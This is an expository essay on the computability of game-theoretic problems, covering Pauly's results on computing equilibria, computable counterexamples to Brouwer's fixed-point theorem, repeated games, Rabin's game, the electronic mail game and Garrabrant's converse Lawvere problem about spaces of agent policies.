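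Pauly uses a pigeonhole argument to prove that robust division is harder than naming a best action. Suppose a program could divide by having a device name the best of ten actions. Take eleven values of *t*, and for each let *s* shrink towards 0. For two of these values, the device can give the same answer infinitely often, and that answer is still correct in the limit. With the answer fixed, the program's output depends continuously on its input. Both sequences of inputs converge to *s* = 0 and *s*·*t* = 0, so the outputs must converge to the same value. But correct division requires them to converge to two different values of *t*, which is a contradiction.

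### How hard is the problem exactly?

Pauly proved that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is exactly as hard as making finitely many All-or-Unique Choices, where no choice may depend on the answer to another. The number of choices depends on the size of the game.

Equilibria are at least this hard to find because two players can play several small games at once and add up their payoffs. Any equilibrium of the combined game contains an equilibrium of each small game. For example, if we combine ten copies of the table above, with different values of *s* and *t*, each player has 1,024 actions, and we can read the answers to ten questions from any equilibrium.

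They are no harder, because a program can imitate the method for integer payoffs. It uses comparisons to choose which actions the players use, then solves the linear inequalities by eliminating one variable at a time. This involves dividing by coefficients that might be 0. The program applies the bounds with the smallest coefficients first, so that bounds with larger coefficients can correct any arbitrary quotient that a division by 0 produces. Pauly also shows how to rearrange the calculation so that no division depends on the result of another.

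The classification stays the same for zero-sum games and for *correlated equilibria*, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and no one gains by disobeying. Correlated equilibria appear to be much easier to find than Nash equilibria when payoffs are integers, but finding them is just as discontinuous when payoffs are real numbers.

With three or more players, the program has to solve polynomial inequalities instead of linear ones, because the players' probabilities are multiplied together. Crook and Pauly show that this problem is at least as hard as the two-player one, and no harder than finitely many All-or-Unique Choices in which later questions may depend on earlier answers. *Dividing by zero* had proved that allowing this dependence makes the choices strictly more powerful, but that two rounds of simultaneous questions are always enough. A program could therefore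 translate a game with more than two players into a two-player game, use any equilibrium of that game to construct a second two-player game, and use any equilibrium of the second to solve the original.

Crook and Pauly leave open whether a single round is enough. They find it plausible, and if it is true, games with many players are exactly as hard as games with two. If it is not, they want to know how many players it takes to make the problem harder.

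### Unique equilibria and changes of mind

Whatever the answer to the open question, a program can compute the equilibrium of a game that has only one. In the example, an agent that knows *s* is positive can wait until the approximations confirm this and then divide. More generally, if a quantity such as one player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, a program can compute that quantity even when it cannot compute an equilibrium.

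Like LLPO, a device for finding equilibria does not help with tasks that have only one correct answer. So even with the device, agents could not compute a rule that selects one equilibrium for each game regardless of which names represent the payoffs. Two agents that measure the same payoffs separately may therefore find different equilibria. This does no harm in a zero-sum game, because one player's strategy from any equilibrium forms an equilibrium with the other player's strategy from any other. In a game where both players want to make the same choice, they may choose differently.

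An agent that is allowed to revise its answer a finite number of times can always find an equilibrium, but it may never know that its answer is final, as with the 0.9 instruction. In the example, it writes approximations to 1/2 until it sees that *s* is positive, then erases them and writes *t*. Crook and Pauly note that a program can use the size of the game to calculate an upper bound on the number of revisions.

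### Guessing an equilibrium

Randomised programs can find equilibria without revising their output, but they sometimes fail. *Probabilistic Computability and Choice* gives a Las Vegas algorithm for All-or-Unique Choice. In the example, an agent using this algorithm picks a random number *y* between 0 and 1 and writes approximations to *y* for as long as *s* might be 0. If it finds that *s* is positive, it computes *t*. If *t* fits the approximations written so far, the agent continues with approximations to *t*. Otherwise, it reports a failure.

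This agent always succeeds if *s* is 0. If *s* is positive but so small that the agent has already written *y* to within 2⁻¹⁰, it succeeds only if *y* is within about a thousandth of *t*, which has a probability of about 0.2%. For smaller *s*, the probability falls further. The probability of success is positive for every game, but no positive number is a lower bound for all games.

No algorithm of this kind can provide such a bound. Suppose a program recognised all its failures and succeeded with probability at least 1% on every game. We give it approximations to the game with *s* = 0. Every run either reports a failure or eventually determines *x* to within 0.001, so after some finite time, at most 0.1% of runs have done neither. The approximations given so far still allow a tiny positive *s* and any value of *t*. Consider 200 values of *t*, spaced 0.005 apart. A run that has determined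 *x* to within 0.001 can be right for at most one of them, while the remaining runs might be right for all of them. The 200 probabilities of success therefore add up to at most 1 + 200 × 0.001 = 1.2, so at least one of them is 0.6% or less, which contradicts the assumed 1%.

The argument fails if a run may wait forever without reporting a failure, as a *Monte Carlo* program may in this setting. In the example, the agent can toss a coin. On heads, it bets that *s* is 0 and writes 1/2, then reports a failure if *s* turns out to be positive. On tails, it bets that *s* is positive and writes nothing until it sees that this is so, then writes *t*. One of the two bets is right in every game, so the agent succeeds with probability at least 1/2. But if *s* is 0 and the coin lands tails, the agent waits forever and never reports a failure, because it never learns that *s* is 0.

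Crook and Pauly show that this trade-off holds for finite games in general. A randomised program can recognise every failure, or have a lower bound on its probability of success that depends only on the size of the game, but not both. Repeating the Las Vegas algorithm until it works does not help, because the agent has to begin writing an answer before it knows whether the current run will fail, and it may never be able to confirm that a run has succeeded.

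### Brouwer's fixed-point theorem

Nash's theorem rests on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous function from a square (or a cube of any dimension) to itself has a *fixed point*, an input the function maps to itself. Finding fixed points is harder than finding equilibria of finite games. As *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016) recounts, Orevkov in 1963 and Baigger in 1985 constructed computable functions from the square to itself that have no computable fixed point. For such a function, no program can print the coordinates of a fixed point, not even one written for that function.

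*Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (Potgieter, 2008) explains how the two constructions work. Both begin with a computable list of intervals that cover every computable number between 0 and 1 but miss some of the others. Pairs of these intervals form rectangles that cover every computable point of the square. Orevkov's function is defined only at computable points and has no continuous extension to the whole square. Baigger's function is defined on the whole square and built in stages. Each stage moves the points well inside the rectangles listed so far and leaves the rest where they are. Near the edge of this region, points move slightly towards a target on the diagonal outside the region. Every computable point eventually lies well inside the region, so the function moves it. The targets converge to a fixed point that is not computable.

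The direction of movement has to turn gradually as the target shifts, which is impossible on a line. In one dimension, every computable function *f* from [0,1] to itself has a computable fixed point. If some fraction is a fixed point, it is computable because every fraction is. If none is, a program can determine whether *f*(*q*) is above or below *q* for any fraction *q*, and can close in on a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval. But no single program can find a fixed point for every *f*, because no program can always determine which case applies.

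In *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem*, Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues (2012) determined exactly how hard it is to find a fixed point. In one dimension, it is equivalent to finding a zero of a continuous function that changes sign. In two or more dimensions, it is equivalent to *weak König's lemma*, the task of finding an infinite path in an infinite tree that branches at most two ways at each step. Kleene had constructed a computable tree of this kind with no computable infinite path. Potgieter describes how to turn the search for a fixed point into a search for a path in a tree. A program divides the square into smaller and smaller squares and discards any square once it can prove that the function moves every point in it. The remaining squares form an infinite tree, and each infinite path through it converges to a fixed point.

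Pauly proved that finding equilibria of finite two-player games is strictly easier than weak König's lemma. If the payoffs are computable, there is always a computable equilibrium, because each All-or-Unique Choice has a computable answer, either the unique *t* or, if every number is allowed, 1/2. The problem is harder when agents follow arbitrary continuous policies instead of best responses. Let *F* be Baigger's function, which maps a pair of numbers to another pair. Suppose agents A and B cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*, and agents C and D cooperate with probabilities equal to the first and second coordinates of *F*(*p*, *q*). A copies C's probability, and B copies D's. All four policies are computable and continuous, but any probabilities consistent with all four would make (*p*, *q*) a fixed point of *F*, which no program can compute.

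Games with infinitely many actions can be just as hard, even with one player. In *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, Peng and Peng (2026) describe a player who chooses an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and is penalized for every initial part that lies outside a given infinite tree. In equilibrium, the player chooses an infinite path through the tree with probability 1. A program given the equilibrium strategy can find such a path by moving at each step to a branch it can confirm has positive probability. With Kleene's tree, the payoffs are computable but no equilibrium is. Peng and Peng also show that a principle weaker than weak König's lemma is enough to prove that approximate equilibria exist with finitely many actions and rational probabilities.

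## Can an agent react to infinite play or to common knowledge?

Suppose a designer instructs an agent to punish exactly those opponents who defect at some point. If the agent watches the opponent's moves, it can punish every defector by starting as soon as it sees a defection. But it can never confirm that an opponent will never defect, because a defection can follow any finite history of cooperation.

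This is harmless if the agent only has to choose its next move. For example, *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, is easy to program. The problem appears when the agent has to take a final action, such as awarding a prize, for exactly those players who never defect. Watching longer or reading the opponent's code doesn't help, because the opponent may be a program that cooperates until it receives the prize and then defects.

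### Opponents with no computable best response

In an infinitely repeated game, a strategy chooses each move based on the history so far. A player's payoff may be the long-run average or a *discounted* average, in which later rounds count for less. An agent may be unable to compute a best response even to a single known program. Knoblauch (1994) proved this for long-run averages in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, showed that it holds even for an opponent that needs little computing time.

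Fortnow and Whang's opponent tests the agent repeatedly, with test number *a* in round 2ᵃ + 1. Each test belongs to one program, and every program has infinitely many tests. The agent fails a test if it makes the same move that the test's program would make given the history up to round 2ᵃ.

The opponent cannot always tell at once whether the agent has failed, because the program may run for a long time or forever. It therefore divides the game into phases, with 2ᵐ rounds in phase *m*, and reserves a later phase for each combination of a test *a* and a step count *k*. It defects throughout that phase if the program for test *a* halts after exactly *k* steps and outputs the move the agent made, and cooperates throughout it otherwise.

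A computable agent fails every test that belongs to its own program. If the program took *k* steps to choose its move, the opponent defects throughout the phase for that test and that *k*. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, the agent earns at most 1 per round during the phase and at most 3 per round before it. The phase is longer than all earlier phases together, so the agent's average is below 2 by the end of the phase. This happens infinitely often. Fortnow and Whang define the long-run average as the lowest level to which the averages keep returning, so the agent's payoff is at most 2.

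An agent with a halting oracle can pass every test. In a test round, it cooperates if the program would halt and defect, and it defects in all other cases. In the remaining rounds it always defects. The opponent then cooperates forever, and because test rounds become very rare, the agent's average is 3, the highest possible. No computable agent comes within 1 of it. (Fortnow and Whang use slightly different payoffs, with which the two averages are 2.5 and 4.)

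If the agent's program takes 5,000 steps to choose a move, the punishment phase begins after more than 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ rounds. Punishment this late matters only because a long-run average does not depend on any finite stretch of play.

Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, found computable strategies with no computable best response under discounting too, but there an agent can come as close to the best payoff as it likes. Suppose each round counts nine tenths as much as the one before. All rounds after the first 100 then have less than 0.003% of the total weight. The agent can try every sequence of 100 moves against a simulation of the opponent, and the best of these earns within 0.0001 of the maximum. (There are 2¹⁰⁰ such sequences, so this is possible only in principle.)

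### Which games have such opponents?

In matching pennies, an agent that knows the opponent's program can simulate it and win every round, and the opponent has no way to punish the agent for earlier moves. Fortnow and Whang show that the agent doesn't need to know which program it faces if the opponent runs in polynomial time. The agent works through a list of all such programs, moving to the next whenever it predicts wrongly and loses a round, and eventually it stops losing.

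Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, show exactly when every computable opponent has a computable best response, if payoffs are long-run averages. This holds when the agent's best reply to each of the opponent's actions gives the highest payoff in the agent's table. Otherwise, some computable opponent has a best response but no computable one. Such an opponent exists in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best reply to defection gives 1 and the highest payoff is 3, but not in matching pennies, where the best reply to either action gives the highest payoff, 1.

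Under the same condition, some computable opponents have no best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the opponent defects until the agent first defects, in round *t*, and after that defects only in rounds divisible by *t* + 1. An agent that first defects in round 9 and then always defects averages 2.8. If it waits until round 99, it averages 2.98. Waiting longer always raises the average, but an agent that never defects averages 0. The long-run payoff is not a continuous function of the agent's strategy, since strategies that wait longer and longer converge to one that does far worse than any of them.

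Dargaj and Simonsen show that a strategy with no computable best response can be part of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so a sensible player might submit one. The opponent mostly follows an ordinary equilibrium strategy and tests the agent only in rounds whose numbers are powers of two, which are too rare to affect the average payoff. Each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, but no program can carry out the agent's strategy.

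### Rabin's game

A game with only three moves can also defeat every program if the players choose from infinitely many options. *Review of Rabin, Effective computability of winning strategies* (Suppes, 1958) describes one that Michael Rabin constructed in 1957. Player I picks a whole number *i*, player II picks *j*, and player I picks *k*, and each sees the earlier choices. Player I wins if *g*(*k*) = *i* + *j*, where *g* is a fixed computable function.

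Rabin chooses *g* so that infinitely many numbers are missing from its outputs, but no program can list infinitely many of the missing ones. The outputs can be the compressible numbers from Friedberg's example. A program can list the compressible numbers by running all programs in parallel, and *g*(*k*) is the *k*-th number on that list. To win, player II has to choose *j* so that *i* + *j* is incompressible, which is always possible because there are infinitely many incompressible numbers.

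Suppose that player II uses a program of 500 bits, and player I picks *i* = 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A program only slightly longer than 500 bits can output *i* + *j* by running player II's program on 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and adding. Since *i* + *j* is at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰, it is compressible. Player I waits for it to appear on the list and names its position there. If player II used a longer program, player I could win by picking a larger *i*.

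Suppes adds that if player II repeats the same computable strategy, player I can find a way to beat it after finitely many plays. Player I still has no winning strategy, because player II has one, though it is not computable.

It can also be impossible to compute whether a player has a winning strategy. In *Undecidable problems*, Poonen (2012) gives a one-move game in which player A picks a number *x* and wins if a given program halts within *x* steps. A has a winning strategy exactly when the program halts.

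With a halting oracle, player II could recognise incompressible numbers and win Rabin's game. Longer games can require much stronger oracles. In *Complexity of Winning Strategies*, Blass (1972) considers games with computable rules in which the players keep choosing whole numbers. Each game has a winning strategy in the *hyperarithmetical hierarchy*, which starts from the computable functions and repeatedly adds a halting oracle for everything below. However, no level suffices for all these games.

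### Searching every infinite play

Infinite play is easier to handle when each move has only two options and a test of the play always gives an answer. Suppose a program reads an infinite sequence of Cs and Ds and, whatever the sequence, halts with "yes" or "no". By the fan theorem, there is a number *n* such that the program never needs more than the first *n* moves. Otherwise, the histories after which it was still undecided would form an infinite tree with at most two branches at each step. Such a tree has an infinite path, and the program would never halt on the play along that path.

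An agent can therefore search all infinite plays for one that passes the test, even though there are uncountably many. Ulrich Berger wrote the first program for this in 1990, and Escardó explains it in *Seemingly impossible functional programs* (2007), on the blog Mathematics and Computation. The program does not need *n* as an input. To choose the first move, it tries C and calls itself to find a continuation that makes the play pass, if one exists. If the resulting play passes, the first move is C. If not, no play that begins with C passes, so the first move is D. It finds the later moves in the same way.

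For example, let the test be whether exactly one of the first two moves is D. The program sets the first move to C, which leaves the test "is the next move D?". It tries C for the next move, which fails, so it chooses D. The play that begins CD passes, so the search ends. In general, the calls end because each move set this way leaves a test that needs fewer further moves. If the play the program constructs fails the test, no play passes.

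The same method decides whether two agents respond alike to every infinite play by searching for a play on which they differ, provided that each agent always halts with a single action. Its speed depends on the implementation. On Escardó's laptop, the simplest version took about a minute to distinguish a program that returns move 10 from one that returns move 20. A version that computes only the moves the test needs did the same for moves 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁰⁰ in less than a hundredth of a second.

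However, an algorithm can check every member of a set of whole numbers only if the set is finite, as Escardó (2008) notes in *Exhaustible Sets in Higher-Type Computation*. It therefore cannot check every round of an endless game.

### When only computable plays count

If all players are deterministic programs, a designer might only require the test to halt on plays that some program can produce. The search then fails because of Kleene's tree, an infinite computable tree with no computable infinite path.

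One such tree consists of the *safe* histories, where a history of *n* moves is safe if, for every *i* below *n*, running program *i* on input *i* for *n* steps does not output move *i* of the history. A program can check this, and there are safe histories of every length because move *i* can always differ from what program *i* outputs. But no computable play stays safe forever. If program *e* produced the play, it would output move *e* on input *e*, so the history would become unsafe once it was long enough.

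A test that reads a play until it becomes unsafe, and only then answers, halts on every computable play, but no fixed number of moves is enough for all of them. For any program *e*, such a test can answer "yes" if *e* halts within *n* steps, where *n* is the number of moves the test has read, and "no" otherwise. If *e* never halts, no play passes. If *e* halts after *s* steps, a safe history of *s* moves followed by Cs forever is a computable play that passes. A search that worked for all tests of this kind would therefore solve the halting problem. *Search over uniformly continuous decidable predicates on the Cantor type* (Escardó 2019), a version for the proof assistant Agda, accordingly restricts the search to tests with a single bound for all plays.

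Dargaj and Simonsen's opponent uses essentially the same tree. Its tests require the agent to play one action if program *t* outputs 0 when given its own number as input, and another if it outputs anything else. An agent that avoids punishment forever traces an infinite path through this tree. Crook and Pauly observe that weak König's lemma captures the difficulty of this repeated game, and that Rabin's game is strictly harder.

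*Weihrauch degrees of finding equilibria in sequential games* (Le Roux and Pauly, 2014) studies infinite games in which each move is 0 or 1. Suppose player 1 wins if play never reaches any of a set of forbidden histories that a program can list. Finding a winning strategy is then exactly as hard as weak König's lemma, even if player 1 makes all the moves. Deciding which player has a winning strategy is equivalent to LPO. Finding a strategy is strictly harder if player 1 must also reach some target, and harder still for more complicated combinations of targets and prohibitions.

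Finding a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which the players would also play optimally from positions they never reach, is harder still. In one of Le Roux and Pauly's games, player 1 earns 1 by moving right forever. If player 1 leaves this path after *n* steps, they choose between a certain payoff of 1/2 and playing another game, *G*ₙ, for 1 or 0. These choices don't have to be optimal in a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 never has to make them. They must all be optimal in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so anyone who has one can tell from it who wins each of the infinitely many games *G*ₙ.

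Le Roux and Pauly conclude that winning strategies and equilibria may be poor predictions for infinite games, because finding a strategy takes players far more computing power than determining who won. They add that one could equally reject the infinite games as unrealistic.

### The electronic mail game

An agent's knowledge of other agents can have infinitely many levels even when the game ends after one move. A fact is *common knowledge* between two agents if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that agents with a large finite number of these levels can behave very differently from agents with common knowledge.

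In a version with simplified payoffs, two agents can each join a project or hold back. Holding back gives a payoff of 0. Joining gives a payoff of 1 if conditions are good and the other agent joins too, and −2 otherwise. Conditions are good or bad with equal probability, and only agent 1 learns which. If they are good, the agents' computers automatically exchange messages. Agent 1's computer sends the first, agent 2's computer confirms it, agent 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message gets lost with probability *e*, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each agent then sees how many messages its own computer has sent.

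Suppose an agent's computer has sent a message and received no reply. Either the message got lost, which has probability *e*, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which has probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The probability that the agent's own message got lost is therefore

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1/(2 − *e*),

which is always more than one half.

If conditions are bad, agent 1 knows this and holds back. If agent 2 has received nothing, conditions are bad with probability 1/(1 + *e*), which is more than one half, so agent 2 holds back too. Suppose agent 1 has sent one message and received no reply. With probability 1/(2 − *e*), agent 2 has received nothing and holds back. If agent 1 joined, it would lose at least half a point on average, so it holds back. After sending one confirmation and receiving no reply, agent 2 reasons in the same way about agent 1, and the argument repeats for any number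 of messages.

When conditions are good and *e* = 0.01, the computers send 100 messages on average. Each agent then typically knows that conditions are good, knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, but they never join. If it were common knowledge that conditions are good, it would be an equilibrium for both to join.

A designer who fixes the agent's policy in advance might accept a small departure from this equilibrium. For example, each agent could join if its computer has sent at least one message. When conditions are good, agent 1 then earns 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 2 with probability 0.01, for an average of 0.97. Waiting for a reply before joining would raise agent 1's average only to about 0.98. But agent 2's designer would then want to wait for one more message, and a long enough series of such improvements would leave both agents with an average close to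 0.

### Beliefs supplied level by level

An agent's *belief hierarchy* lists its beliefs about the conditions, then its beliefs about the other agent's beliefs, and so on. In the usual *product topology*, two hierarchies are close if they nearly agree on many of the lowest levels. In the electronic mail game, the hierarchies converge to common knowledge in this sense as the number of messages grows, but equilibrium behaviour does not change.

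*Topologies on Types* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2006) defines a stricter notion of closeness based on behaviour. An action is *rationalisable* if it is a best response to some belief under which the other agents also choose only rationalisable actions. Two hierarchies are close if, in any given finite game, nearly the same actions are approximately rationalisable. Hierarchies that converge in this sense also converge level by level, but the electronic mail game shows that the converse fails.

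Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability*, prove that the problem is general. They assume that for every action there are possible conditions that make it best whatever the others do. Then, if an action is rationalisable under a given belief hierarchy, there is another hierarchy, arbitrarily close to the first in the product topology, under which it is the only rationalisable action. So if joining and holding back are both rationalisable under common knowledge, a change in beliefs at very high levels can make either one the only rationalisable choice.

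None of these papers considers what programs can compute, so what follows is an inference from the continuity theorem. A program that receives the hierarchy one level at a time acts after finitely many levels, so it ignores the rest. If it joins under common knowledge, it also joins after some finite number of messages, when an agent that follows the equilibrium would hold back. Together with Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem, this means that no deterministic program can always choose a rationalisable action in such games. Whatever it does under common knowledge, some hierarchy that begins in nearly the same way makes the other action the only rationalisable one. The loss from this mistake need not shrink as the hierarchies get closer, unlike the loss from a mistake near the tie in matching pennies. After any number of messages in the electronic mail game, an agent that joins loses at least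 half a point on average if the other agent would hold back without receiving the first agent's last message.

The inference does not apply if common knowledge reaches the agent as a single finite fact. Suppose the input is either the number of messages sent or the word "public", which means that both agents have seen an announcement of good conditions and have seen each other see it. A program can join when it reads "public" and hold back for every number. The finite statement implies all the levels, so the agent does not have to check them one by one. But the statement must be true, and the agents cannot make it true by exchanging messages that may get lost.

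## Can a space of agents contain every continuous policy?

A computable agent that responds only to behaviour has a continuous policy. Scott Garrabrant's *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* asks whether, conversely, there could be a space of agents in which every continuous policy for responding to those agents belongs to one of them.

Let *X* be the set of possible agents, with a topology that specifies which agents are close to each other. Let *E*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that agent *a* cooperates with agent *b*. The policy of *a* is the function that takes each *b* to *E*(*a*, *b*). The problem is to find a space *X* and a continuous function *E* such that every continuous function from *X* to [0,1] is the policy of some agent. Garrabrant states this as the problem of finding a continuous map from *X* onto [0,1]^*X*, the space of all continuous policies.

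We can easily find spaces that lack some continuous policies. For example, if each agent is a number *a* between 0 and 1 and cooperates with everyone with probability *a*, the space contains only constant policies. We can add agents with other policies, but the larger space has more continuous functions on it, and we would have to add agents for those too.

Garrabrant wants *E* to be continuous in *a* so that a small change in an agent makes only a small change in its policy. Continuity in *a* also allows agents to respond to each other's behaviour. For example, an agent might cooperate with *b* with the same probability that *b* cooperates with some fixed agent *c*. This policy takes *b* to *E*(*b*, *c*), so it is continuous only if *E* is continuous in its first argument. Garrabrant wants the space to contain every continuous policy so that a designer can choose any of them.

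If behavior did not have to be continuous in *a*, we would only need at least as many agents as continuous policies. A continuous function on [0,1] is determined by its values at the rational numbers, so there are no more continuous policies than real numbers. We could therefore give each number between 0 and 1 its own policy and include every continuous policy, but two nearly identical agents could then behave in completely different ways.

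### Lawvere's fixed-point theorem

A diagonal argument is the natural first attempt to prove that no space of agents contains every continuous policy. Suppose there are three agents, and each always cooperates (C) or always defects (D) against a given opponent.

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | C | C | D |
| Agent 2 | D | D | D |
| Agent 3 | C | D | C |

The agents play C, D and C against themselves, so the policy "do the opposite of what your opponent does against itself" plays D, C and D, which is not a row of the table. We cannot add a fourth agent with that policy, because when it played itself, it would have to do the opposite of what it does.

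F. William Lawvere published the general theorem in 1969. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* describes Cantor's theorem, Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem as instances of it. For agents, the theorem states that if a space contains every continuous policy with actions in some set *Y*, then every continuous function *g* from *Y* to itself has a fixed point.

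To prove this, consider the policy that takes *b* to *g*(*E*(*b*, *b*)). It is continuous, so some agent *a* has it, which means that *E*(*a*, *b*) = *g*(*E*(*b*, *b*)) for every *b*. Setting *b* = *a* gives *E*(*a*, *a*) = *g*(*E*(*a*, *a*)), so *E*(*a*, *a*) is a fixed point of *g*.

If the only actions are C and D, the function that swaps them has no fixed point, so no space contains every continuous policy. The same is true if the actions form a circle, as when each agent names a time on a clock face. Moving the time forward by one hour is a continuous function with no fixed point, so no agent can always name a time one hour later than the one its opponent names when that opponent plays against itself.

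When agents choose a probability of cooperating, Lawvere's theorem does not rule out a space with every continuous policy, because every continuous function from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. For example, suppose an agent cooperates with probability 1 − *y* when its opponent cooperates with a copy of itself with probability *y*. The function that takes *y* to 1 − *y* has the fixed point 1/2, so this agent would cooperate with itself half the time. However, the theorem does not prove that a space with every continuous policy exists.

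This gives Garrabrant a second reason to look for such a space. If one exists, the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem would follow from Lawvere's theorem, which would connect the theorems behind Nash equilibria with those behind self-reference.

### Copying an opponent

Garrabrant (2017), in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, also asks for a stronger property. The map from agents to their actual policies is *ubiquitous* if, for every continuous rule that assigns a policy to each agent, at least one agent already has the policy that the rule assigns to it. This implies the original property, because a rule may assign the same policy to every agent.

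A ubiquitous map would provide a perfect FairBot, an agent that always cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. Suppose the rule assigns each agent *b* the policy "cooperate with each agent *a* with the probability that *a* cooperates with *b*". Because the map is ubiquitous, some agent *F* has the policy that the rule assigns to it, so *E*(*F*, *a*) = *E*(*a*, *F*) for every *a*. The original property guarantees only that, for any fixed agent *c*, some agent treats each opponent as that opponent treats *c*, but that agent need not be *c*.

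With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, if a player cooperates with probability *p* and its opponent cooperates with probability *q*, the player earns 1 + 2*q* − *p* on average. Against FairBot, *q* equals *p*, so the player earns 1 + *p* and does best by always cooperating.

The same property would provide an UnfairBot *U*, which cooperates with probability 1 − *q* when its opponent cooperates with probability *q*. When FairBot meets UnfairBot, their probabilities must be equal and add up to 1, so both are 1/2. If the agents had to choose definite actions, this meeting would be a paradox. FairBots that search for proofs avoid the paradox because they do not always match their opponents. Garrabrant notes that this makes them fair only in a weaker sense.

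Approximate versions exist as ordinary programs. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability *q*, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, which is within ε of *q*. We can write a similar UnfairBot that cooperates unconditionally with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and does the opposite. With ε = 0.01, the two programs halt with probability 1 when they play each other, and they cooperate with probabilities of about 0.505 and 0.500.

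### Why familiar spaces are too small

Suppose again that each agent is a number between 0 and 1, but let *E* be any continuous function. Since *E* is continuous on a square, it is uniformly continuous, so there is some distance *d* such that no agent's probability of cooperating differs by more than 1/2 between two opponents less than *d* apart. No agent therefore has a policy that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of *d*/2, even though such a policy can be continuous.

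David Simmons generalised this argument in comments on *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, proving that no metric space works if "continuous" is replaced by "uniformly continuous" throughout. If some agents are arbitrarily close together, a policy can change more steeply between two of them than *E* allows. If there is a minimum distance between agents, every policy is uniformly continuous, including "cooperate with *b* if *E*(*b*, *b*) is at most 1/2, and otherwise defect". An agent with this policy could neither cooperate nor defect against itself.

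The argument is harder for ordinary continuity, because there may be no single limit on how steep the agents' policies are. Suppose that *X* is a metric space made up of countably many *compact* groups of agents. A group is compact if every infinite sequence of its members has a subsequence that converges to a member. Take opponents *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃, … that converge to a different opponent *y*. (If there is no such sequence, every policy is continuous and the previous argument applies.) For each group *i*, there is a number *n*ᵢ such that, for every *n* ≥ *n*ᵢ, each agent in the group has probabilities of cooperating with *y*ₙ and with *y* that differ by less than 2⁻ⁱ. We can choose the numbers *n*ᵢ to increase with *i*.

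A policy can defect against *y* but cooperate with probability 2 × 2⁻ⁱ against *y*_*n*ᵢ and every later opponent in the sequence before *y*_*n*ᵢ₊₁. This probability falls to zero too slowly for the policy to belong to any of the groups. The policy is still continuous along the sequence, and Tietze's extension theorem extends it continuously to all other opponents. So the space lacks at least one continuous policy.

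This excludes the real line, Euclidean spaces of any finite dimension, curved surfaces and their higher-dimensional analogues, and every countable metric space. It also covers Simmons's strongest result, about locally compact *Polish* spaces. A Polish space has a complete metric and a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point. A space is locally compact if every point has a compact neighbourhood.

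### Agents that are infinite sequences

The space of all infinite sequences of whole numbers is Polish but is not a countable union of compact groups, so the argument about slow convergence does not apply to it, but the overlapping test does. Suppose each agent is such a sequence, and consider a policy that reads *b*'s sequence until the part read so far proves that *E*(*b*, *b*) is below 2/3 or that it is above 1/3. The policy cooperates if the first is proved, or both at once, and defects if only the second is proved. Its response depends on a finite part of *b*, so it is continuous. But no agent can have this policy, because the agent would cooperate with itself with probability 1 after proving that the probability is below 2/3, or with probability 0 after proving that it is above 1/3.

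A short extension of this argument excludes all the remaining Polish spaces. Hurewicz proved that a Polish space that is not a countable union of compact sets contains a closed copy of the space of infinite sequences. This copy provides an opponent *b*ₛ for each sequence *s*. Every Polish space is a continuous image of the space of infinite sequences, so each *s* also names an agent *a*ₛ, and every agent has a name. Applying the overlapping test to *E*(*a*ₛ, *b*ₛ) gives a definite action against every *b*ₛ, and Tietze's theorem extends this policy to all other opponents. If some agent had this policy, it would be *a*ₛ for some *s*, and its action against *b*ₛ would contradict the result of the test.

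The argument works only if the names of agents form a closed set within the space of agents, and continuous policies on that set extend to the whole space. Spaces without a metric need not meet these conditions, so one of them may still contain every continuous policy.

### No continuous way to find the agent

Garrabrant originally asked for a *homeomorphism*, which would match agents and policies one to one, continuously in both directions. Sam Eisenstat proved that this is impossible. According to *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, he argued that with a homeomorphism, Lawvere's proof would produce a fixed point of *g* that varies continuously with *g*. The proof turns *g* into a policy, takes an agent with that policy, and uses the agent's probability of cooperating with itself as the fixed point. A homeomorphism would make each of these steps continuous.

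A family of functions that Bauer and Hanson (2024), in *The Countable Reals*, use for a related purpose shows why fixed points cannot vary continuously. For each number *t*, let

*g*ₜ(*y*) = max(0, min(1, *y* + *t*)).

If *t* is positive, *g*ₜ moves every number up, stopping at 1, so 1 is the only fixed point. If *t* is negative, the only fixed point is 0. At *t* = 0 every number is a fixed point. Any choice of fixed points must therefore jump as *t* passes through 0, just as the best response in matching pennies jumps at 1/2. Szymik (2012) studies the same requirement for other spaces in *Homotopies and the universal fixed point property* and finds that it seriously restricts them.

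Eisenstat's argument uses only the homeomorphism's map from policies to agents. So even if a space contains every continuous policy, no continuous function picks an agent that implements each policy. A program that receives better and better approximations to a policy might still find a suitable agent, but its choice would have to depend on which approximations it received.

### McCallum's preprint

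McCallum (2020) claims to settle the original question in the preprint *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*. Its negative theorem states that no topological space *X* works, provided that the continuous policies on *X* themselves form a suitable space. This would cover many spaces without a metric.

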